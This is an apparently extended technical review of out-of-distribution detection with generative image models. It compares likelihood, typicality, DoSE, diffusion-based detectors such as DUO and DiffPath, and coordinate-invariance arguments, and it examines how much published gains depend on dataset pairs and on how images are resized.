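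DiffPath's results depend heavily on how the images are prepared. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment from the original DiffPath paper in which the AUROC on CIFAR-10 → CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged and 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk. Enlarging an image blurs it, so the near-perfect score probably reflected blur.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) later ran DiffPath with a diffusion model trained on CelebA. It reached 1.000 on CelebA → CIFAR-10 but only 0.328 on SVHN → CelebA. The outliers in the second test came from the diffusion model's training dataset, which may have made their paths look unremarkable. But the same setup reached 0.885 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA, where the outliers also came from CelebA.

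Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep a whole vector of statistics from several noise levels to identify the kind of outlier as well as its presence. The kind matters because someone might want to repair a corrupted photograph but retrain the model on a new class of object. In their tests of existing detectors on CIFAR-10, most kinds of outlier were easy to separate from inliers, but the scores of different kinds overlapped heavily, and neither clustering nor a supervised classifier could reliably recover the kind from them.

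The chosen statistics respond to different changes. With a model trained on butterfly pictures, SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from inliers. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, changed sharply for CIFAR images but stayed fairly stable for the blacked-out ones. The differences in LPIPS also grew at later steps of the process, which is a reason to keep values from several noise levels instead of averaging them.

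LPIPS compares images using the features of a pretrained network, so some of the information in this vector comes from outside the diffusion model. Such information can matter a lot. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, the similarity from their pretrained classifier detected SVHN better by itself than the complete method did. Showing that the combination of statistics produces a gain would require testing how well the pretrained features do alone.

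### Reconstruction error and sensitivity

DUO combines only two statistics, both from a diffusion model trained on the inliers. The obvious one is reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. This can fail for much the same reason as the likelihood. For an ideal denoiser, Javid and colleagues show that the average error on outliers minus the average error on inliers equals

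$$\underbrace{E_q - E_p}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{M}_{\text{mismatch}\,\ge\,0}$$

where $E_q$ is the error that the best possible denoiser for the outliers would make on them, and $E_p$ is the same quantity for the inliers. The mismatch $M$ is the extra error from using the inliers' denoiser on outliers. These terms play the roles of entropy and divergence in the likelihood decomposition. House numbers are simple and easy to denoise, so with models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mismatch made up for only 18% to 51% of the difference in difficulty. SVHN images therefore had the lower error.

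The other statistic measures how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the noisy image. Suppose all inliers lie on two parallel sheets and the outliers lie halfway between them. With enough noise, an image could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser predicts a point near the middle. This prediction is nearly right for outliers and wrong for inliers, which reverses the reconstruction score. But a small change to an image near the middle changes which sheet is more likely, so the model is unusually sensitive there.

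To measure this, DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how the features in one layer change. It then adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of those changes, which capture the strongest responses. Javid and colleagues choose the settings without any real outliers:

1. They rotate and flip held-out inliers and select the decoder layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals.
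2. For that layer, they keep the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among unaltered inliers, relative to its average.
3. They standardise both statistics on inliers to get $z_R$ for reconstruction and $z_J$ for sensitivity, and use the altered images again to choose the weight $\gamma$ in the final score:

$$S(x) = \gamma z_R(x) + (1-\gamma) z_J(x)$$

This procedure assumes that a layer that reacts to rotated images will also react to real outliers. It selected middle layers, where the AUROC for detecting altered images was 0.87 for CIFAR-10 and 0.69 for SVHN. Layer-by-layer tests on real outliers support this choice. For SVHN outliers, sensitivity rose in the middle of the network but changed little or fell at the output.

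A weighted sum can benefit from a statistic that is useless or slightly misleading alone. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be the average shifts that outliers cause in the two standardised statistics, and let $\rho$ be their correlation on inliers. The best linear combination separates the averages by $d$ standard deviations, where

$$d^2 = \Delta_J^2 + \frac{(\Delta_R - \rho\Delta_J)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

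For example, suppose $\Delta_J = 1$, $\Delta_R = -0.2$ and $\rho = -0.5$. The reconstruction statistic then shifts slightly in the wrong direction on outliers, yet giving it a weight of 0.25 raises the separation from 1 to about 1.06. The two statistics tend to deviate in opposite directions on inliers, so combining them cancels some of their random variation.

Javid and colleagues plot the effect of the weight for two dataset pairs. A mixture of reconstruction error and sensitivity worked best for both, even though reconstruction error alone reversed the ranking for one of them. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the house numbers also had the lower reconstruction error, yet the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.986, so most of the signal there must come from sensitivity. Changing the number of directions, the size of the nudges, the number of eigenvalues or the number of noise samples in the sensitivity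 estimate had little effect, with the average AUROC staying between 0.892 and 0.901.

With the default settings, DUO averaged 0.897 over 12 dataset pairs. EigenScore, which uses the spectrum of the denoiser's uncertainty, averaged 0.838, and the best detector based on reconstruction averaged 0.817. DUO is also much faster than EigenScore, taking 0.28 seconds per image instead of 9.48, because it needs 197 network evaluations rather than 7,000. But it failed on some pairs, such as CIFAR-100 → CelebA, where it scored 0.544 and DiffPath scored 0.887.

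Independent researchers should check the CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 result in particular. DUO had an AUROC of 0.876 and EigenScore 0.880, while the other 11 detectors in the comparison scored between 0.476 and 0.618. The two methods share an author, Shirin Shoushtari, and DUO follows EigenScore's evaluation protocol. Each test used only 500 inliers and 500 outliers, but the standard error of an AUROC near 0.6 is about 0.02 at that size, which is too small to explain the gap. Some baseline scores also differ from earlier measurements. WAIC has an AUROC of 0.760 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN in this comparison, while Morningstar and colleagues found 0.143.

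## Can any fixed set of statistics catch every kind of outlier?

No fixed set of statistics can catch every kind of outlier. Zhang and colleagues proved that every single-input score, even one computed from a perfect model of the training data, fails to distinguish some outlier distributions from the inliers. Adding statistics changes which outliers a detector misses, so choosing them means making an assumption about which outliers matter.

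### Every detector has a blind spot

Take any rule that accepts 95% of inliers, and let $A$ be the set of inputs it accepts. Suppose that the outliers follow the inlier distribution $p^*$ restricted to $A$:

$$q(x) = \begin{cases} p^*(x)/0.95 & \text{if } x \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This distribution differs from $p^*$ because it never produces the 5% of inliers that the rule rejects, yet the rule never flags anything drawn from it. These outliers are harmless, since they all look like ordinary inliers. But the rule also misses every other distribution confined to $A$, and $A$ can contain very strange inputs. For the typicality test, $A$ contains the vector that just repeats two numbers.

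In their proof, Zhang and colleagues construct outliers that a score detects no better than chance at any threshold. They keep the distribution of the score the same but change which inputs produce each value. In their example, the inliers follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and the score is the log-density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. They make an outlier by drawing an inlier and flipping the sign of its second coordinate if its two coordinates have different signs. The outliers occupy only two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin have the same distribution as those of the inliers. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for both the log-density and the typicality score.

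A second statistic, the product $x_1x_2$, detects some of these outliers. It is positive for all of them but for only half of the inliers, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. No score can do better, because the inliers with a positive product look exactly like outliers. Other outliers can be made by swapping an inlier's coordinates whenever the second is larger. The swap changes neither the distance nor the product, so no score built from these two statistics can beat chance on them. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so there are far more ways to make outliers that a handful of statistics would miss.

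The proof assumes that different inputs can share the same value of the statistic. This assumption fails for a statistic that keeps the whole image, but the detector must still accept or reject each input, and the argument about $A$ applies to any rule for doing so.

Zhang and colleagues also write that the typicality score is no better than chance whenever the likelihood is no better than chance. This is true when outliers and inliers have the same distribution of log-likelihoods, but the likelihood can have an AUROC of 0.5 even when those distributions differ. For example, if both distributions are Gaussian with the same mean but the outliers have twice the standard deviation, the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.5 and the typicality score has an AUROC of 0.70.

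The theorem still allows one score to outperform another on every kind of outlier that a user meets in practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only once researchers have specified the relevant outliers.

### Do relevant outliers lie inside the data distribution?

The typical-set account depends on the assumption that relevant outliers, such as images of house numbers for a model trained on CIFAR-10, lie within the support of the data distribution (the set of inputs it can produce). Zhang and colleagues consider this implausible.

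They argue that no test can perfectly separate two distributions whose supports overlap. A defender of typicality can answer that the error may be negligible. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and a Gaussian with half its standard deviation have the same support, yet the best rule for telling them apart has an error probability below $10^{-149}$. The claim also needs a stronger condition than overlap. In another of their examples, all outliers lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, inside the support of the two-dimensional Gaussian. A rule that flags equal coordinates makes no errors, because the Gaussian produces them with probability zero.

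Overlap also allows a wrong model to detect outliers better than a perfect one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a model whose density is proportional to $p^*(x)/q(x)$ would give the best possible likelihood score for outliers from $q$. Zhang and colleagues showed this effect by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted held-out samples worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but its likelihood detected CelebA faces better (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96). A defender can accept this result, since a model's errors may happen to favour the inliers over a particular kind of outlier.

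The choice of the typical set over other sets is harder to defend. Consider sequences of 100 independent binary digits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.75. The all-ones sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any one sequence with 75 ones, but the typical set excludes it. Zhang and colleagues add the all-ones sequence to the set and remove one of the sequences with 75 ones. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, so being small and probable doesn't distinguish the typical set from other sets.

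The typical set treats all sequences with the same number of ones alike, while the swap singles out one sequence. This makes the swap arbitrary only if the number of ones is the feature that matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the same point with a high-dimensional Gaussian. The origin has a highly atypical length, but the average of its coordinates is perfectly typical. In 3,072 dimensions, the all-ones vector has exactly the typical length, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high.

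Zhang and colleagues argue instead that models misestimate densities, giving some simple images far too much. An unusually high likelihood is then a warning sign, and the typicality test and DoSE work because they correct a known error. To support this, Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to give low density to outlier images and found that this did not worsen its likelihood on inliers. Equally good density models without the reversal therefore exist, although ordinary training doesn't seem to find them.

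A defender of typical-set checks can also reply that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking the *model's* typical set, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. That check requires no claim about what the true CIFAR-10 distribution contains.

The other reply is that the assumption of separate supports is fragile. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that the slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset makes its density positive everywhere. But the typical-set account requires the density at house numbers to be high, not just positive. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by 30 grey levels in every pixel value. The noise model then lowers the house number's log-density by $3{,}072 \times 30^2/2$, or about 1.4 million nats. Glow instead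 gives SVHN a log-density about 2,300 nats higher than CIFAR-10's. Misestimation therefore seems the more plausible explanation for this pair, although the typicality test can be useful under either account.

### A perfect model in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument applies even in one dimension with no estimation error. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's output should not depend on how the input is encoded. But density does depend on the encoding, as the change of colour format showed. Stretching a region by some factor divides its density by that factor, and squeezing it raises the density.

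Suppose a factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to one metre, and the side length $x$ has density $2x$. We can also describe the same boxes by their face area or volume.

| Description | Density | Box with 0.1 m sides | Box with 0.9 m sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, $x$ | $2x$ | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Face area, $x^2$ | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume, $x^3$ | $2/(3x)$ | 6.67 | 0.74 |

The small box has the lower density and looks like the outlier if the model measures boxes by side length. The large box looks like the outlier if the model uses volume, and all boxes look equally normal if it uses area. The typicality test also depends on this choice. It flags the small box first if the model uses side length or volume, but every box has a gap of zero if it uses area.

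Le Lan and Dinh prove that the problem is general. An invertible map can turn any strictly positive density on a convex region into a uniform one. Another map can give every point almost any chosen density by stretching a single coordinate.

They also give an example with pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are spread over many shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the white pixels all fall in a tiny region of colour space, so their density is as high as that of the black ones, and a density rule flags only the dark grey. (The paper prints the share of white as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities match only if it is $1/1001$.)

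Zhang and colleagues reply that a point outside the support stays outside it in any coordinates. A perfect model would therefore still give it zero density, if the supports really are separate. Adding a little noise makes the density nonzero, but no ordinary recoding would remove the illustrative deficit of 1.4 million nats. For comparison, the colour conversion in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* changed the log-densities of 20 CIFAR-10 images relative to each other by at most about 3,400 nats.

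The choice of coordinates also can't fully explain the reversal. Le Lan and Dinh note that their argument doesn't directly apply to discrete inputs, where an invertible recoding leaves each probability unchanged. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values and still ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10.

### Which scores survive the change?

A change of coordinates adds a term to an image's log-likelihood, and this term is the same for every model. The change leaves a score unaffected if the term cancels or does not appear in the score.

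| Score | Unchanged? | What the user still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, typicality, WAIC | No | Input format |
| Variance of log-likelihoods in an ensemble | Yes | How to obtain the networks |
| Difference between two log-likelihoods | Yes | The second model |
| Gradient with respect to the parameters | Yes | How to measure its size |
| Glow's latent log-density | Yes | The network that assigns the codes |
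| Glow's log-determinant | No | Input format |
| Frequency of a fixed statistic | Yes | The statistic and its scale |

In an ensemble, the extra term shifts the mean log-likelihood but not the variance, so it changes WAIC but not scores based only on disagreement.

In a difference of two log-likelihoods, the term cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the outliers cancels too, at least on average:

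$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x) - \log p_2(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_2) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$$

Changing coordinates can change the entropy of a continuous distribution but not a KL divergence. But the choice of second model can still depend on the coordinates. For example, Ren and colleagues train theirs on images corrupted with uniformly random pixel values, and values that are uniform in red, green and blue are not uniform in hue, saturation and brightness.

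The gradient is also unaffected, as explained earlier, and *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric* proves the same for the gradient of a VAE's lower bound. The paper cautions that the network's built-in biases remain, because the parameters often encode assumptions about which inputs are similar. Measuring the gradient's size requires another choice, because rescaling the weights changes a plain norm.

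Changing the input format changes Glow's log-determinant term but not an image's latent code, so the latent density term stays the same. But even the true density doesn't determine the code. Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution, such as a Gaussian, unchanged. Two flows could therefore assign every image the same density but split it differently between the two terms. When the separate terms reveal outliers, as they did for Morningstar and colleagues' face model, the result depends partly on which codes that model learned to assign to images.

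If a statistic is a fixed property of the object, such as the side length of a box, its distribution doesn't depend on the input format. But DoSE fits a density to the statistic, and that density depends on how the statistic is expressed. In the box example, the small box looks rare if the statistic is side length and common if it is volume. A p-value based on ranks among held-out inliers avoids this problem, because cubing every value doesn't change their order.

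Invariance therefore narrows the choice of score but doesn't settle which statistics to use. Morningstar and colleagues tried to compare statistics with an upper bound on how often inliers would look atypical. Several statistics had indistinguishable bounds, so the team combined those statistics. The bound depends only on the inliers and the fitted density, so it can't be used to predict which outliers a statistic will catch. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, their combination reached an AUROC of 0.973 on SVHN but only 0.533 on upside-down CIFAR-10 images.

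### Do generative scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors built from classifiers. A classifier learns to separate the training classes, so it may ignore features that would reveal a new class. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector based on distance in that feature space had an AUROC of 0.537. This argument does not apply to generative models, which learn to model the whole image.

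They object to generative models because $p(x)$ isn't the quantity a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is an outlier are proportional to $p(x|\text{outlier})/p(x)$, and a model of the inliers gives only the denominator. In their example, inliers follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and outliers follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact inlier model has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the inliers very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because it then ranks larger values as more outlying.

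That example relies on knowing where the outliers are. If they were centred at −2, the shifted model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the exact model would still have 0.855. So an accurate density model can be the safer choice when the direction is unknown, even though it is not the best for either kind of outlier.

Li and colleagues' experiments with generative models mostly test the plain likelihood or a close variant. In one, they fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features, and detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. In another, a diffusion model's loss failed badly on pictures of textures but did reasonably well on pictures of plants and animals. They did not test DoSE, but their conceptual criticism also applies to it, because how often a statistic's value occurs among inliers gives no information about how often it occurs among outliers.

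A dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds shows why the choice of statistic matters. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so under a model of breeds, every dog looks like more of an outlier than any cat. A user who wants to detect other animals would do better with a statistic that only distinguishes cats from dogs. Likelihood ratios come closer to measuring what the user wants, but they require a good guess about the outliers.

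The paper also criticises the use of epistemic uncertainty to detect outliers. With unlimited data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters, although outliers still exist. In a small classification experiment, more training data made detection worse. The same argument applies to WAIC in the Gaussian model analysed earlier, where the variance shrinks to zero as the training set grows, leaving only the likelihood. With real networks, the variance on unfamiliar images may shrink much more slowly, so the argument doesn't show that ensembles fail at realistic dataset sizes.

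Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That requires some knowledge of the outliers, and their experiment shows that this knowledge may have to be specific. They trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third class for outliers, which contained cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines.

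## How much do the gains depend on the dataset pairs?

Most of the published improvement over the plain likelihood comes from a few dataset pairs, usually ones with SVHN as the outliers. Kim and Yoon scored ten pairs with ResFlow. One of their baselines, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to several statistics of the flow, resembles DoSE. This baseline averaged an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.613 for the likelihood. But its whole advantage came from the three pairs with SVHN outliers. On the other seven, its average AUROC was 0.02 lower than the likelihood's.

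DoSE's own results are similarly uneven. In Morningstar and colleagues' 28 tests with models trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, DoSE beat the likelihood by an average of 0.044. CIFAR-10 → SVHN accounts for three quarters of that gain, and without it the average is 0.011. But in half of these tests the likelihood already reached at least 0.99, which left little room for any score to improve. The 28 tests also exclude their models trained on CelebA, where they report that DoSE succeeds on CIFAR images and the likelihood fails.

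### The same pairs in four papers

The table lists results for scores that combine several statistics. The number in brackets is the AUROC of the plain likelihood in the same experiment.

| Test | DoSE, Morningstar and colleagues | DoSE, rerun by Bergamin and colleagues | DoSE, rerun by Bomatter and colleagues | Mixture, Kim and Yoon | Fisher's method, Bergamin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
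| Model | Glow; VAE for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Glow (Adam) | Flow matching | ResFlow | Glow (Adam) |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.973 (0.064) | 0.782 (0.063) | 0.802 (0.105) | 0.892 (0.026) | 0.861 (0.063) |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.569 (0.520) | 0.570 (0.521) | – | – | 0.578 (0.521) |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.976 (0.914) | 0.966 (0.932) | 0.432 (0.496) | 0.405 (0.635) | 0.902 (0.932) |
| CIFAR-10 → mirrored CIFAR-10 | 0.507 (0.501) | – | – | – | – |
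| CIFAR-10 → upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.533 (0.505) | – | – | – | – |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.988 (0.990) | – | – | 0.993 (0.997) | 0.988 (0.991) |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.998 (0.931) | 0.957 (0.122) | – | 0.849 (0.880) | 0.884 (0.122) |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 (0.998) | – | – | 0.992 (0.979) | 1.000 (1.000) |

The experiments differ in their setup as well as their models. Kim and Yoon copied grey images into three colour channels. Bergamin and colleagues set aside 3,000 test images for calibration. Bomatter and colleagues replaced the log-determinant with its flow-matching counterpart and fitted the densities to 10,000 training images.

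The gain on CIFAR-10 → SVHN is reproducible, since every combination is far better than the likelihood, but its size is much less certain. DoSE misranked about 3% of image pairs in the original experiment and 20% to 22% in the two reruns. Architecture probably does not explain the gap between the two Glow results, because both teams used three blocks of eight coupling layers with 400 hidden channels. Morningstar and colleagues penalised large weights heavily to prevent memorisation, which may have improved their result.

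On SVHN → CIFAR-10, the plain likelihood beats all three combinations, but by at most 0.004, so the extra statistics do little harm there. A second version of DoSE, which uses a support vector machine to draw one boundary around all the training statistics, does worse, scoring 0.962.

### Pairs on which little is gained

No score in the table does much better than chance on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100. If inlier and outlier scores were both Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of CIFAR-10 images would flag only 8% of CIFAR-100 images at an AUROC of 0.57. The weak signal is probably real, because Bergamin and colleagues' combination averaged an AUROC of 0.592 over five retrained hierarchical VAEs, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

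Nalisnick and colleagues excused this failure by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two share no classes. A true subset would have limited how well any detector could perform, because some of the "outliers" would be inliers.

Similar subject matter doesn't fully explain the low scores either. The published comparison in which WAIC scored 0.14 on SVHN with VAEs also used a reduced CIFAR-100 without vehicles, people or nearly all the animals. The remaining pictures of flowers, furniture and landscapes look nothing like the classes in CIFAR-10, yet all five scores still had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.63 with PixelCNN++. The white-noise test on prediction errors reached 0.80 with a VAE but only 0.58 with PixelCNN++. The results seem to depend on the low-level difference between the datasets and how a particular model responds to it.

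DoSE also does poorly on flipped images. Besides its near-chance results on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.520 on mirrored SVHN images and 0.510 on upside-down ones, although a person would notice many of the reversed digits. Flipping an image leaves its colours, contrast and amount of detail unchanged, so statistics that mainly reflect these properties will hardly change. With the VAE trained on MNIST, DoSE did worse than the likelihood on mirrored digits (0.760 against 0.839).

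### Scores that reverse on another pair

The same VAE comparison includes the background likelihood ratio (BLR), the method in which Ren and colleagues subtract the log-likelihood of a model trained on corrupted images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, BLR has the best result of any method on SVHN and the worst on ImageNet.

| Outliers | Likelihood, VAE | BLR, VAE | Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | BLR, PixelCNN++ |
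|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| CelebA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Constant images | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the VAE, the ratio's AUROC is almost exactly one minus the likelihood's, so the ratio mostly ranks images in the opposite order from the likelihood. The ratio appears to succeed on SVHN because the likelihood ranks SVHN backwards.

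The noise result is odd, because a model trained on corrupted images should give random noise a relatively high likelihood, which should make the noise easy for the ratio to flag. The sign in this column may be reversed. If so, correcting it would make the ratio score about the same as the likelihood, as it did when Morningstar and colleagues reran the method with Glow. Whatever the cause, the ratio would have ranked first in the comparison if SVHN had been the only test set.

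Testing both directions of a pair exposes such cases. Suppose that a score $S$ doesn't depend on the training set at all, as with the length of a compressed file. Ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(A \to B) + \mathrm{AUROC}(B \to A) = P(S(b) > S(a)) + P(S(a) > S(b)) = 1$$

where $a$ and $b$ are random images from the two datasets. The average over both directions is therefore exactly 0.5, however impressive one direction looks. The next table gives these averages for Kim and Yoon's ten pairs.

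| Average of both directions | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Distance from the sphere | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.511 | 0.893 | 0.962 | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.511 | 0.861 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.869 | 0.922 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.508 | 0.899 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.721 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.488 | 0.486 | 0.442 | 0.545 |
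| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 0.929 | 0.611 | 0.106 | 0.870 | 0.530 | 0.920 |

On the three pairs with SVHN, the likelihood's average is barely above 0.5. Its near-perfect result on SVHN → CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it recognises unfamiliar images, because the model gives SVHN the higher likelihood whichever dataset it was trained on. The five corrections do much better on these three pairs, but none of them beats the likelihood on the other two.

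The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.972 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST but 0.087 in the reverse direction, so it mostly measured a fixed difference between clothing and digits. The complexity correction fell from 0.881 to 0.341 when the direction was reversed. The latent code's distance from the theoretical sphere, which worked very well with SVHN, scored 0.207 and 0.006 in the same two directions.

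The plain gradient norm has the same problem with some models. It looked strong on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86. Bergamin and colleagues found the following when they trained on SVHN and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers:

| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Likelihood | Gradient norm | Score statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.982 | 0.267 | 0.954 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.992 | 0.918 | 0.982 |
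| Glow (Adam) | 0.991 | 0.566 | 0.964 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.994 | 0.101 | 0.986 |

With the hierarchical VAE, SVHN images had the larger gradient in 81% of image pairs when the model trained on CIFAR-10, and in 90% when it trained on SVHN itself. Large gradients there seem to be a property of house numbers more than a sign of novelty. The score statistic, which rescales the derivatives, avoids the failure. (The text next to these results names CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST as the training sets for which the gradient norm fails, but the results themselves are for SVHN and MNIST.)

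### How the images are shrunk

The results for CIFAR-10 → CelebA disagree so much partly because they were computed on different versions of the outlier images. CelebA photographs measure 218 × 178 pixels and must be shrunk to 32 × 32 to match CIFAR-10. Bergamin and colleagues tried three standard resizing methods on the same trained models. The table gives AUROCs for Glow (RMSProp).

| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | Bilinear | Lanczos | Nearest pixel |
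|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.534 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Typicality | 0.393 | 0.622 | 0.888 |
| Score statistic | 0.656 | 0.787 | 0.929 |
| Both tests, Fisher's method | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.939 |
| Both tests, DoSE | 0.587 | 0.763 | 0.942 |

Shrinking the face images by taking the nearest pixel instead of using bilinear interpolation raises the likelihood's AUROC by 0.40, far more than the difference between any two scores in the same column. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, which makes the faces smooth and easy to predict. Taking the nearest pixel keeps abrupt jumps between neighbours, so the faces are harder to predict and their likelihood is lower. A detector tested on these sharper images may be responding to jagged edges as much as to faces.

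Bergamin and colleagues note that their nearest-pixel results resemble those of Morningstar and colleagues, while their bilinear results resemble those of several other groups. The difference in interpolation probably explains much of the split in the cross-paper table, where DoSE scores above 0.96 in two columns and a similar combination scores below 0.5 in the other two. The models also differ, so the match is only suggestive. Bomatter and colleagues always shrink the larger images rather than enlarge the smaller ones, because enlarging them made the same pair almost trivially easy for DiffPath. This removes one artefact, but an interpolation method must still be chosen.

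### What an average rank counts

Morningstar and colleagues summarise their results by ranking the methods on each test and averaging the ranks. DoSE averages 1.2, ahead of the likelihood at 2.2, typicality at 2.7, WAIC at 3.06 and the likelihood ratio at 4.19. An average rank doesn't reflect the size of each difference, so beating the likelihood by 0.006 on mirrored photographs counts as much for DoSE as beating it by 0.909 on SVHN.

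The average also depends on which tests are included. The next table shows the average recomputed for the 28 tests without CelebA-trained models, where tied methods get the better rank. The second column leaves out the eight tests with uniform or Gaussian noise, and the third also leaves out flipped images.

| Average rank among five methods | All 28 tests | Without noise (20) | Other datasets only (12) |
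|---|---|---|---|
| DoSE | 1.29 | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| Likelihood | 1.89 | 2.15 | 2.33 |
| Typicality | 2.68 | 3.25 | 2.92 |
| WAIC | 2.75 | 3.15 | 3.17 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.79 | 4.10 | 4.42 |

DoSE stays first in all three columns, and removing the noise tests widens its lead over the likelihood, so those easy tests do not explain its good rank. They do affect the order further down, where typicality is ahead of WAIC but falls behind it when they are removed. DoSE's rank depends more on how ties are treated. If tied methods share the average of their ranks, DoSE's average rank over all 28 tests rises from 1.29 to 1.79, because it often ties with other methods at 1.000.

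Using fewer dataset pairs can change which method ranks first. With SVHN as the training set and the four other photograph collections as outliers, the likelihood has an average rank of 1.25 and DoSE 1.50. The likelihood would therefore rank first in a benchmark of only those pairs, even though the two methods never differ by more than 0.003.

### Fitting a score without training on outliers

A method can be fitted to a known pair even when its models are trained only on inliers, if researchers choose the statistics, settings or architecture after seeing which outliers the method catches. Suppose that ten candidate scores each have a true average AUROC of 0.60 over many pairs and vary independently from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of the ten on a given pair would have an AUROC of about 0.83 there on average, but it would still average 0.60 on a new pair.

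Published work contains mild forms of this selection. Bergamin and colleagues compared two versions of their Fisher information estimate by AUROC on CIFAR-10 → SVHN and used the better one, with a combined score of 0.730 against 0.718, for all their experiments. Choi and colleagues changed their VAE's training objective after early results on outliers were poor. Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that the log-determinant was unusually high for SVHN when Morningstar and colleagues chose it as one of DoSE's statistics for Glow. It would have been a natural choice anyway, because a flow offers few other summaries of an input.

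Morningstar and colleagues also made at least one choice that favoured the competing methods. They used VAEs with only two latent dimensions, and using more made those methods much worse but barely affected DoSE.

They argue that users don't need to choose the statistics very carefully. In their experiment on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, adding 10,000 statistics of random noise lowered DoSE's AUROC by only about 0.01. That pair is unusually easy, because DoSE starts at 0.998 and the digits' statistics are extremely rare among clothing images. Noise does more harm when the signal is weaker. If each statistic is roughly Gaussian, its log-density has a variance of 0.5 among inliers, so the three that DoSE uses for Glow have a total variance of 1.5 if they are independent. Adding 100 useless statistics raises the total to 51.5. On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, this would cut an AUROC of 0.57 to about 0.51.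 Even on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, about 80 statistics designed to mislead had the same effect as the 10,000 random ones.

### Evidence from tables and altered images

The largest test so far of whether the original problem is general used tabular data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* tested a flow on all 47 tables in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly-detection problems. The flow trained on half of the normal rows, and the test set contained the other half and all the anomalies. Its likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, while the best of the 13 other detectors averaged 0.836. The likelihood's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, which describes yeast proteins, and most of the other detectors also fell below 0.5 on that table.

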